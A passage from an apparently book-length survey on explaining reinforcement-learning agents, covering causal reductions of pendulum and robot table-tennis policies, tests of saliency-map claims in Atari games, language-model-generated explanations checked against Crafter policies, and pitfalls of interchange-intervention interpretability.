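4. It learns τ, which computes Z from the states and actions, and ω, which computes J from the shifts, together with the line that relates Z to Y.

The main training objective is the consistency loss from the earlier discussion of tests, averaged here over the sequences of shifts i. It splits into two parts:

L_cons = E_i[ KL( P̂^(i)(Z) ‖ P^(ω(i))(Z) ) + E_Z KL( P̂^(i)(Y | Z) ‖ P^(0)(Y | Z) ) ].

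P̂^(i) is the distribution in the recorded episodes, P is the distribution in the small model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are the same. The first part is large if the shifts move Z by a different amount than ω gives. The second is large if shifting the actions changes the relation between Z and Y, which happens when some of the actions' effect on the reward does not pass through Z.

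This divergence is hard to compute in general, so the program replaces the recorded distribution with a Gaussian that has the same means, variances and covariance. With a nonlinear τ, this creates a loophole, because Z can have several separate peaks and still match on those figures. Kekić and colleagues therefore add a normality term:

L_norm = E_i[ W₁( P̂_std^(i)(Z), N(0, 1) ) ], with L_total = L_cons + η L_norm.

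Here "std" means Z is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, W₁ measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and η sets the weight of the term. In a test on small artificial models, the term helped a lot when the shifts were weak compared with the noise and made little difference otherwise.

### Maps that people can read

An unrestricted neural network could compute Z, but then a user would have a second network to explain. For the control tasks, τ is instead a sum of bell-shaped bumps:

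τ(X) = Σ_j Σ_t Σ_k w_{j,t,k} · exp( −(X_t^j − μ_{j,t,k})² / 2σ_{j,t}² ).

X_t^j is the value of variable j at time t. The positions μ and widths σ of the bumps are fixed, and training adjusts only the weights w. The map ω has the same form, with the shifts as inputs. For each variable, the user sees a heat map with time on one axis, the variable's value on the other, and colour showing the contribution to Z. A strong colour at one spot might show that episodes in which the arm is pulled back at step 60 tend to earn more.

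This form adds up the contributions of different variables, so it can't show that the effect of one depends on another. For the corridor cart, turning is 9 points better than going straight if there is a hazard, which happens in one run in five, and 1 point worse if there isn't. An additive map has to give turning a single effect. If random shifts made the cart turn regardless of the hazard, the average effect would be 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point in favour of turning, which is wrong in both situations. Similarly, the right height for a racket depends on the height of the ball, but the heat maps can show only which heights are good on average.

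### When only one explanation fits

The proof by Kekić and colleagues that an exact solution is unique, up to rescaling Z and adding a constant, rests on five assumptions:

- each detailed variable is a function of its causes plus noise, and the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards;
- rewards do not influence later states or actions;
- the noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero;
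- Z has some effect on Y, so α ≠ 0;
- the solution is exact for all possible shifts of all state and action variables.

The proof compares the average of Z under two candidate maps. Both must give the same average for every shift, so the difference between the maps must average to zero over the noise at every shift. With Gaussian noise, this is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere. The Fourier condition is needed because, if the noise were spread evenly over an interval of length 1, a wave with period 1 would also average to zero at every shift.

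A second result shows that an exact solution exists for a family of models. In these models, the noise is Gaussian and the outcome depends on the states and actions through a weighted sum of X − f(X), the difference between each variable and the value predicted from its causes. Few real rewards have this form. For example, a pendulum's reward depends on its angle, whether or not the angle was predictable. Kekić and colleagues do not claim that the family covers every case.

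Real tasks can also break the uniqueness assumptions, which require additive noise. In a deterministic simulator, the current state and action completely determine the next state, so the transitions have no noise. When a motor's random error grows with the force it applies, the noise isn't additive.

A more serious problem is that the reinforcement-learning experiments shift only the actions, while the theorem requires shifts of the states as well. Suppose an action A leads to a state S, which leads to a reward Y, and each step adds independent Gaussian noise to the previous value. If S is the cause Z, the small model is exact. But if only A is shifted, choosing Z = A is also exact, because the noise in S then counts as part of the noise in Y. Shifting S would rule out this solution, since the reward would change while A stayed the same. Without such shifts, the theorem doesn't justify preferring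 a map that highlights the state over one that highlights the action.

The number and range of shifts also matter. For linear models, it is enough to have unshifted runs plus as many independent sets of shifts as there are shifted variables. For the nonlinear method, Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts don't cover their full range, infinitely many maps could reduce the consistency loss to zero.

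A test of the theory used ten randomly generated models, each with nine possible causes and one outcome. The consistency loss fell almost to zero, and the learned maps converged to the known solutions. But these models were built to satisfy the conditions for an exact solution, all nine variables were shifted, and general neural networks replaced the readable maps. The test therefore confirms that the training works where the theorem applies, but it is not evidence that the maps in the control tasks are unique.

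### Two pendulum policies

In the pendulum task, the motor is too weak to lift a hanging pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build momentum. With θ = 0 as the upright position, the reward at each step is

R = −θ² − 0.1 × (angular velocity)² − 0.001 × (torque)².

The program shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the total reward of the remaining steps as Y.

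For one trained policy, A, the maps separated episodes in which the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise from those in which it started on the left and swung anticlockwise. The first group earned more reward, which is surprising because the task is the same in both directions and the starting positions are drawn evenly. The held-out episodes with the ten highest and ten lowest predicted rewards fell into the same two groups.

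*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) then compares average rewards by starting side, a check that does not involve the maps. The average is −28.01 ± 0.04 for starts on the right and −30.38 ± 0.04 for starts on the left. The gap is about 8% of the reward and far larger than the error. Since the physics and the reward are symmetric, the policy must be causing the gap. One could find out where the policy goes wrong by giving it pairs of mirror-image states and looking for cases where it does not choose opposite torques.

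For policy B, the useful result came from ω. More negative torque would have raised the reward, especially towards the end of the period with shifts. The pendulum's recorded paths suggest that this is because the policy does not reliably hold the pendulum upright. It lets the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then applies positive torque to swing it through a full turn. Negative torque at the top would have stopped the fall.

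The evidence that negative torque helps is fairly strong, because it comes from shifts that the program chose at random. But ω receives only the shifts, not the angle, so the conclusion that the torque is needed at the top is based on looking at the paths. One could test this conclusion directly by adding a little negative torque whenever the pendulum is near the top and measuring the reward.

### Robot table tennis

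In the harder task, the agent controls a simulated robot arm with four joints through eight air-pressure commands for its artificial muscles. It has to return a ball from a launcher to the centre of the opponent's side. It receives a reward only at the end of the episode. The reward is 1 for a perfect landing and falls with distance from the centre to a minimum of −0.2. If the agent misses the ball, the reward is minus the smallest distance between ball and racket.

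The heat map for the joint that drives the swing shows that episodes go well if the arm is drawn back before the ball arrives and comes forward as it arrives, and badly if the arm comes forward too early. The maps for the ball show that balls are harder to return if they travel towards the outer edge of the table or bounce close to the net.

Kekić and colleagues checked the ball findings by plotting where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more passed on the outer side, which fits the maps. But a plot of misses does not show the miss rate. If the launcher sends more balls to the outside, more misses will occur there even if those balls are no harder to hit. Comparing the percentage of each type of ball that was missed would show which types are harder.

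They report no separate check of the swing timing. Swinging early could plausibly cause the failures, but it could also be a symptom of something else, such as an unusual ball that both confuses the policy and is hard to hit. Delaying the swing by a few steps in those episodes would show whether the timing causes the failures.

How the data were prepared may also affect the maps. An episode ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, but a miss runs on until about step 130. The program then fills the steps up to 150 with zeros. The values at step 110 are therefore zeros if the robot hit the ball and real data if it missed, and τ could use this difference to predict the reward. Z would then partly reflect the result of the episode instead of its cause. The reported findings concern the period before and around the hit, where this problem does not arise directly, but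 cutting off every episode before contact would be safer.

### What the linear version misses

The linear version also works on these tasks, and Kekić and colleagues compared the two versions by looking at their maps. For policy B, both versions indicate that more negative torque would help. For policy A, the linear weights in the first half were unstable and did not separate the clockwise and anticlockwise swings. In table tennis, the linear version correctly identified the period around the hit as decisive.

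A linear weight can represent only whether a higher or lower value is better at a given time, so it cannot capture a joint angle that is best in the middle of its range or show which ball positions cause trouble. It still makes sense to run the linear version first, since it is simpler to train and was enough to find one of the two pendulum faults. Comparing how well each version predicts the reward in held-out episodes would be more informative than comparing pictures.

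### What the shifts can reveal

The shifts are experiments on actions, so ω has a clear causal meaning, but the colours that τ gives to states are based largely on differences that arose without intervention. This doesn't matter for the pendulum's starting position, because the simulator draws it at random, which is as good as an intervention. But the arm's angle at step 80 depends on the ball, the policy and the arm's earlier movements, so its link with the reward is weaker evidence of a cause.

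The shifts must be large enough to stand out from the noise but small enough not to turn the agent into a different, clumsier one. Kekić and colleagues chose the size at which the average reward begins to fall noticeably. Their method can therefore miss faults that appear only after a large disturbance, such as a hard knock to the arm.

Independent shifts also largely cancel out. If each of 75 shifts has a typical size of σ, their sum is about √75 ≈ 8.7 times σ, whereas a steady push of size σ would add up to 75σ. The data therefore contain very little information about what would happen if the agent consistently pushed a bit harder. Shifts that last for several steps would cover such cases better.

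The method also needs many episodes. Each control experiment used 10 million, with 100 episodes for each of 100,000 sequences of shifts. For the pendulum, this meant 2 billion steps, compared with 1 million for training the policy. Collecting the table-tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor time. At two seconds per episode, a real arm would have to run continuously for about 230 days, so in practice the method needs a simulator, and its findings depend on the simulator's accuracy.

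### Performance and choice

These experiments all use reward as the outcome, so the method explains how well the agent does rather than why it chooses its actions. Like other reward-based methods, it could omit the lamp from its explanation of the corridor cart. An engineer would then learn that the cart sometimes fails to turn for hazards without learning the reason.

The same method could be used to study a policy's choices, although Kekić and colleagues do not try this. The outcome Y can be any number computed from the episode, so it could be the cart's steering angle at one moment. One would then shift what the policy observes instead of what it does. If the policy responds gradually to brightness, making the lamp slightly brighter or dimmer would change Y, while changing the spill would not. If the policy switches abruptly at some level of brightness, small shifts would not change Y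 unless the lamp was already near that level.

Policies that choose from a short list of actions need a different kind of disturbance, because "left" can't be shifted slightly towards "right". Kekić and colleagues suggest changing the numbers from which the policy computes its action probabilities. They also expect agents with image inputs to need a preliminary step, such as dividing the image into objects. Without this step, an 84 by 84 frame with 128 bumps for each pixel would require about 900,000 weights, and the weights for one pixel would describe the ball in one episode and the table in the next.

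## Checking an explanation against the agent

Anyone who has a policy and a simulator can test an explanation by running the policy again under changed conditions. The test has six steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction about the agent's actions that could turn out wrong.
2. Change the named factor in the simulator and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the policy on the changed state and record its action.
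4. Compare the result with controls, such as random explanations and an untrained agent.
5. Repeat the test in situations that training did not cover.
6. Find out whether people who have the explanation predict the agent better than people who don't.

### A prediction that could fail

"The cart pays attention to the lamp" is hard to test because it doesn't mention an action. A more testable claim is "If the lamp goes out while the spill stays in place, the cart will drive straight on", because the first trial could disprove it. It helps to write down the prediction before the trial, along with the result that would count against it. Lu and colleagues didn't do this when they interpreted their video-game masks.

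Researchers have often skipped this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims about agents based on saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one of these, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to the route and found that the agent did not eat it.

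Some of the claims seem impossible to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game *Seaquest* had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. It is unclear what the agent would have to do to prove this wrong. To avoid such claims, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

The behaviour at the end is the useful part, because a tester can observe it.

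### Moving the bricks

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on agents they had trained to play Atari games. They used three types of saliency map:

- Jacobian maps, which use the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel;
- perturbation maps, which blur a small region and record how much the policy's output changes;
- object maps, which cover a recognised object with the background colour and record how much the action values change.

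For the tests, they used ToyBox, a version of the games in which the experimenter can set every part of the game's state.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular explanation of agents trained to play *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The explanation is that agents aim for a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers. A saliency map with a bright patch on the tunnel seemed to support this. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in a second test mirrored the ball and paddle too. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the mirrored tunnel should have been just as bright, but the pattern did not carry over in either test. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right, so its salience depended heavily on location.

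This counts against the usual reading of the map. It doesn't settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the test measured saliency, not where the ball went. One could settle that by starting many games from the same position, except with the tunnel on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest, and comparing where the agent sends the ball.

The second test did look at behaviour. *Amidar* is a game similar to *Pac-Man*, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because the agent died early. The displayed digits play no part in the game itself, so the agent must have been using them.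 Lu and colleagues' decision to treat the scoreboard as non-causal would have been wrong for this agent. (A score of 3,000 at the start of a game is also unfamiliar, so the size of the effect may exaggerate how much the agent relies on the score in normal play.)

The saliency of the score barely responded to any of these changes. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, while its table gives very small p-values for three of the four, but all four are weak whether or not they are significant. A map can therefore mark a real cause and still give almost no information about how the agent uses it.

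The third claim was that *Amidar* agents watch nearby enemies in order to avoid them. On the perturbation maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were weaker and mixed in sign, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. The object maps showed no consistent pattern in ordinary play and almost no effect from moving the enemies.

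Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools and should not serve as explanations by themselves. Their evidence covers only three case studies in two games and one training algorithm, but one counterexample is enough to show that a bright region does not guarantee the behaviour people infer from it. Their method also works for any explanation that names a factor.

Testing is still uncommon. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counts up to 2024, only 55 compare their explanations with another method's. One exception is a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, which measures the fidelity, stability and computing time of methods that rank features. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) also supports the warning about untested explanations. In that study, language models wrote explanations of agents with the help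 of standard explanation tools. Fewer than one in five of the predictions drawn from these explanations came true unless a program first tested the claims.

### Measuring the action

The most direct measurement is the policy's next action. For a deterministic policy, one can count the share of test states in which changing the factor changes the action. If the policy gives probabilities, a suitable measure is

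½ Σ_a | π(a | s) − π(a | s′) |,

where s′ is the changed state. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two states have no possible action in common.

Reward over a whole episode, which Atrey and colleagues used for *Amidar*, is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because one different action changes the states that follow and leads to further differences. A lower total therefore shows that the factor mattered somewhere in the episode, but not where.

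A result of "no change" also needs an upper bound on how often the action could change. If a tester moves the spill in 200 randomly chosen states and the cart's action never changes, it could still change in up to about 1.5% of states (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a dependence that shows up in one state in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials with no change.

### Inputs the network has never seen

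Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state and then had the game render the image. Many explanation methods instead edit the image directly, by blurring part of it or painting over it. The game doesn't produce blurred patches or grey squares, so the network never learned how to respond to them.

Suppose a tester covers the cart's lit lamp with a light grey square and the cart still turns. The network may be responding to the square as it would to a lit lamp, so the tester can't conclude that the lamp is irrelevant. If the cart goes straight, the cause could be the missing lamp or the strange square. Placing the same square on a bare stretch of wall would at least show whether the square has an effect of its own.

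Atrey and colleagues call edits that change only the pixels "distortions". A "semantics-preserving" change alters the game's state but keeps the concept being tested. Mirroring the bricks, for example, keeps the tunnel. They also warn of "fat-hand" changes, which accidentally alter something else that matters. For instance, moving the player to test its reaction to one enemy also changes its distance from the other enemies.

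The best solution is to change the state in the simulator and redraw the whole frame. Without a simulator, one can copy pixels from real frames. For example, an unlit lamp copied from another frame of the same corridor resembles the network's training data far more than a grey square does. To test a mask, one can fill the hidden part with content from many different real frames and measure how often the action stays the same. The edges of the filled area may still look odd, but the result no longer depends on the network's response to one particular filler.

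Saulières describes another approach, by Wäldchen and colleagues, in which an agent playing Connect Four sees only the cells that an explanation method marks as important. The method's score depends on how often the agent wins. The approach avoids the problem if the agent has trained on partly hidden boards, since hidden cells are then normal for it.

A simulator can also produce unfamiliar inputs. The lamp and the hazard always coincided in the cart's training, so any test that separates them shows the cart something new. An unfamiliar input is worth testing if it could arise in use. The cart's response to a grey square therefore matters little, but bulbs burn out, so its response to an unlit lamp beside a spill is worth knowing even if training never included that case.

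### How much agreement is worth

Controls show what score a bad explanation would get. The simplest is to guess the agent's most common action every time. If this guess is right in a share F₀ of cases and the explanation has fidelity F, then

corrected fidelity = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

Corrected fidelity is 0 for an explanation that does no better than always guessing the agent's most common action, and 1 for a perfect explanation. Lu and colleagues' best masks for *Gopher* reproduced 84.58% of the agent's actions. If the agent picked one action 80% of the time, a figure assumed here for illustration, the corrected fidelity would be (0.8458 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.23. The masks could then reach 84.58% by reproducing every instance of the common action and only about 23% of the others.

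The corrected figure depends heavily on this assumption. It would be 0.69 if the most common action made up 50% of the total, but if that action made up 90%, the masks would do worse than the constant guess. A fidelity score should therefore come with the frequency of each action, and preferably a separate score for each.

A learned mask should beat random masks that keep the same share of the picture. The comparison is unfair if the random masks consist of scattered pixels, because these break up every object on the screen. Connected regions of similar size and shape are fairer, as are masks the method produced for other frames. Suppose 30 out of 999 random masks do at least as well as the learned one. The probability of such a good result by luck alone is then about (30 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 3.1%.

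Another check is to give the policy random weights and run the explanation method again. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some explanation methods give similar outputs even after the model's parameters or training labels have changed. If the map for an untrained *Gopher* agent also highlights the farmer and the gopher, it probably does so because they stand out in the picture. Methods that learn their masks must learn them again for the untrained policy.

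An untrained network may only repeat one action, so it is easy to tell apart from the trained agent. A second trained agent that behaves differently is a harder control. If the two trained agents take the same action in the same state for different reasons, the explanations of that action should differ.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey with its own experiments, tests the stability of attributions by measuring how much they vary across similar states, where lower variance is better. Its control is weak because random attributions could not plausibly have scored better than the method being tested.

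| Task | Variance of causal explanations | Variance of random attributions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| LunarLander | 0.023 | 0.074 |

A fixed list that always ranks the pole's angle first would have zero variance and beat both columns, even though it uses no information about the agent. The untrained-network control would be a much harder test here, because these explanations come from a model of the environment, and swapping in an untrained policy would change them only through the states it visits.

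### New situations

An explanation that passes a check on familiar states may fail when two factors that coincided in those states no longer do. The same survey gives an example from CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The agent received four physical measurements and eight extra inputs that hinted at the best action during training. When the experimenters replaced the hints with noise, the agent's average return fell from 416 to 15. An agent trained on the four measurements alone scored 500 in both conditions.

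The collapse shows that the first agent relied on the hints. Someone explaining the agent from its training runs could easily have said that it responds to the angle of the pole. That explanation would have matched the log well, because the hints pointed to the right action and the right action depends on the angle. The collapse doesn't show which of the eight hints mattered, since all of them changed at once. Finding out would require replacing them one at a time and in groups, and recording the agent's next action.

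Reasonable new situations for the cart would include every combination of lamp and hazard, other corridors, dimmer and brighter lamps, and spills of different sizes. If the explanation failed only in strong sunlight, it would still hold in other conditions, but it should state that limit.

### Letting a program run the tests

Testing every claim by hand is slow, so Kim and colleagues use a language model. In their method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), the model drafts an explanation from the output of several explanation tools. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each. If a claim rests on an unreliable tool or on the model's general knowledge, the model plans up to three tests of it.

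The tests run the policy itself. One tool edits the state and returns the policy's new action. Another searches for an edit that changes the action, and accepts it only after running the policy to confirm. If the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the program can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If the agent still makes it, the program deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is ambiguous or the edited state is impossible, the program treats the claim as inconclusive and either omits it from the final explanation or marks it as uncertain.

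To evaluate this, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench around Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning. They trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker looks for diamonds, Item Hoarder collects as many items as it can, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The state consists of 104 named features that a program can edit. Each of the 41 scenarios has a policy, a state and a question, such as why the agent made a pickaxe instead of a sword or when it will sleep.

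The language model behind FAX also evaluates the explanations. For each one, it writes five predictions, each pairing an edit to the state with the action the explanation implies the policy will take. The program makes each edit and runs the policy, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. The language model also rates how informative the explanation is.

| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
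|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| FAX with general reflection in place of the tests | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The row with general reflection is a well-chosen control. The model rereads and rewrites its draft but can't query the policy, and the draft barely improves. When Kim and colleagues scored both versions on identical drafts, the tests added 0.22 to the score (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and helped in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Fluency doesn't indicate faithfulness, since the model without tools scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness.

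Even with the tests, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison also has some weaknesses, most of which Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The tests for each explanation come from its own claims, so an explanation with a few narrow claims may get easier tests. FAX also queries the policy more often than the other methods do, and no control had the same number of extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. All the language models came from one family, and nobody checked whether the explanations help people. It would also be useful to know how often guessing the policy's most common action would correctly predict the action after an edit.

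A further experiment shows why the policies need unusual habits. On three standard data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without any tools scored 0.74, slightly above FAX at 0.70, where chance is 0.5. The model could apparently guess the classifiers' outputs from general knowledge. When Kim and colleagues removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the model without tools fell to 0.60 according to their tables (0.68 according to their text), while FAX scored 0.71. Similarly, if an agent plays sensibly, an explanation of it could score well just by describing sensible play.

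### Testing whether people predict the agent better

The last step is a user study, but by Saulières's count only 55 of the 238 papers include one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that these studies often rely on users' ratings of confidence or understanding. Such ratings measure users' opinions, not whether the explanation helps them do anything. In the study of action influence models, for example, participants made better predictions but did not report significantly better understanding.

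Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied reward decomposition in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They divided 124 people among four versions of a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars for the different kinds of reward the agent expected, and one saw both. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. This makes some sense, because it takes both to see which rewards the agent expects and what on the screen those rewards depend on. Either may still help alone, since the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

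Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring what people do with an explanation, particularly when they debug an agent or work alongside one. For the cart, an experimenter could tell people that it sometimes hits spills, ask them to find the fault, and measure the share who identify the lamp or the time they need. Gyevnar and Towers would still use ratings as a complement, which seems right because people may refuse to use an explanation they find confusing.

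*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses another task with a right answer, identifying the agent's goal. Experimenters can score the answers because they know which reward they used in training. But someone can know the designers' goal for the cart and still predict the wrong action when the bulb fails.

Tests with people also need cases that training did not cover. If the lamp and the hazard disagree in 10 of 20 cases, people who believe the cart avoids hazards will get only 10 right, while people who know about the lamp can get all 20.

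People who read any explanation may pay more attention than people who read none, so a study could give a third group an equally long and fluent explanation of a different agent. This control serves the same purpose as a random mask. If the third group predicts the cart's behavior as well as the group that read the real explanation, the content of the real explanation did not help.

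## Agents and behaviours these methods cannot explain

A tester can check the lamp explanation because the simulator has a separate control for the lamp. Many agents come without a list of such factors, so a program has to learn them from images or from the activity inside the agent's network. Several different sets of factors may fit that data equally well.

### Different factors, same data

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover hidden causal variables from raw observations. A basic result in the field is that observations do not determine these variables without interventions or strong assumptions.

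Suppose that two independent factors fix everything that varies in the cart's camera pictures: z₁, the brightness of the lamp, and z₂, the size of the spill. Each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2.

The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. Reversing the rotation recovers z₁ and z₂, so a suitable function can produce exactly the same pictures from u₁ and u₂. No number of pictures could therefore distinguish the two pairs, and every other angle of rotation gives another such pair. The argument also holds for other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching.

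A cart that responds only to the lamp, z₁, depends on one factor in the first description (z₁, z₂) and on both in the second (u₁, u₂), because z₁ = (u₁ + u₂) / √2. Both descriptions predict every action, so fidelity cannot distinguish them. A preference for sparsity would select the first description for this cart, but the second for a cart that responds to z₁ + z₂.

Interventions can distinguish between the two pairs. If a tester raises the lamp's brightness by 1 and leaves the spill unchanged, z₁ rises by 1 and z₂ stays the same, while u₁ and u₂ both rise by about 0.71. Someone who knows that the lamp's switch affects only one factor can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. Theorems in the field extend this idea by showing that the factors are unique except for their order and scale, given enough interventions that each target a single factor and technical conditions on how the factors produce the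 picture. Even then, one can't tell from the data whether the right factor is brightness or, say, its logarithm.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that causal factors are generally unobservable and that extracting them requires supervision signals and interventions. But their intervention on the scoreboard is too coarse to isolate a single factor.

An explanation may not need to separate every factor. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation preserve a causal abstraction built on blocks, which are groups of numbers that together represent one concept. For example, rotating the two coordinates of a ball's position preserves an explanation that cites the position, but not one that cites the horizontal coordinate alone. The theory applies only when the blocks and the abstraction are already known, so it does not help to find them. A simpler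 option is to use the simulator's own named variables, but this misses any factor that nobody listed.

### Maps that are too flexible

Researchers who look inside a network face a related problem. Suppose someone claims that the cart's network first works out whether there is a hazard and then turns if there is. A common way to test such a claim has four steps:

1. Choose an invertible map φ that converts the activity of one layer into new variables, and reserve some of these for "hazard".
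2. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Copy the hazard variables from the source run into the base run, convert back with φ⁻¹, and run the remaining layers.
4. Check whether the output is the one that the claimed algorithm would give after the same swap.

The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize it.

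Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ this test is empty, because any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- each layer keeps all the information about the input;
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each output;
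- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern, φ can act as a lookup table, arranged so that each swap results in a pattern with the required output. The claimed algorithm is then in φ rather than the network.

Their experiments show that a program can find such maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps worked worse in the third layer of a small trained network, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex map, even networks with random weights scored over 80%.

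In a second task, language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, which goes beyond the theorem, since these models cannot solve the task. On the matching task, however, alignment with an algorithm that copies the first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the network that computed φ was too small.

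Allowing only linear maps is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to justify for game-playing agents than for large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports the restriction for large language models, noting that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained one. But it also cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, and game-playing agents are often small and recurrent.

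Another remedy is to test φ on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. They advise deciding case by case how complex a map may be.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Parasite Features*. One direction in a language model's activity may record whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, while an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two into one variable. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb. They found such a map in a billion-parameter model.

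A more worrying case involves a hypothesis that researchers had thought plausible, that a model with 8 billion parameters stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation identified a variable that passed the swap test. Changing this variable could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But deleting the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

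*Parasite Features* also detects the problem by moving the activity to many points in the two dimensions and recording the output at each. Ordinary inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs if the feature is real, whereas for a parasite, the direction that separates the inputs is at right angles to the one that changes the output.

The cart's network could have the same fault. It may encode the spill without using it, and a linear map could connect that encoding to the direction that controls turning. The swap test would then support the claim that the cart turns in response to hazards. Removing the spill in the simulator while keeping the lamp fixed would refute that claim without any map.

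### Causes in the agent's memory

Testing inputs works well for the cart because the cart reacts only to the current frame. Suppose a new cart can see the spill only from an earlier corner. The frame at the junction looks the same whether or not there is a spill ahead, but the cart turns if it saw one from the corner. No feature of that frame can explain why the cart turns in some runs and goes straight in others.

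A log of visible frames would also give a misleading account of the consequences. In the log, going straight always earns 0 and turning always earns −1, so turning looks like a waste. But the cart goes straight only when there is no spill. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the general formulas for a hidden variable u that affects both the action and the reward:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

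E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

Here u indicates whether there is a spill, which happens in one run in five. If the cart were forced to go straight at the junction, it would earn 0.2 × (−10) = −2 on average, so always turning would be better than always going straight. Randomly changing the action, as Kekić and colleagues do, would show this but would not show what the cart remembers.

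### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game with a recurrent network. The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it an explicit model of the game for simulating moves. Its network has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each action.

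Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either fact can also be "never". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's activity, to predict these facts. A probe given the activity at only one square did far better than one given the board itself, so the probes were not computing the plan themselves. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

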